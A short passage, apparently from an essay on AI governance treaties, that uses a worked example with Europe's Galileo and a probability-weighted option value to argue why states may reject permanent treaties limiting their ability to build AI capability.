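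This reply works well for a treaty lasting five or ten years. A permanent treaty also takes away the option to build later, which a state may become able to do as a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Europe, for example, had no satellite navigation system of its own when it decided to build Galileo. Suppose the poor state in the earlier table has a 30 per cent chance that building will one day be worth 61 to it, and otherwise the value stays at 5. Its right to build is then worth about 22 today (0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 5), and the required *r* rises from zero to 0.39. The state should still accept a yearly risk of 2 per cent over 30 years, but it should no longer accept 5 per cent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that control over how AI is built and governed at home has become a widely shared priority, which suggests that many governments already value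 this option even though they could not use it now.
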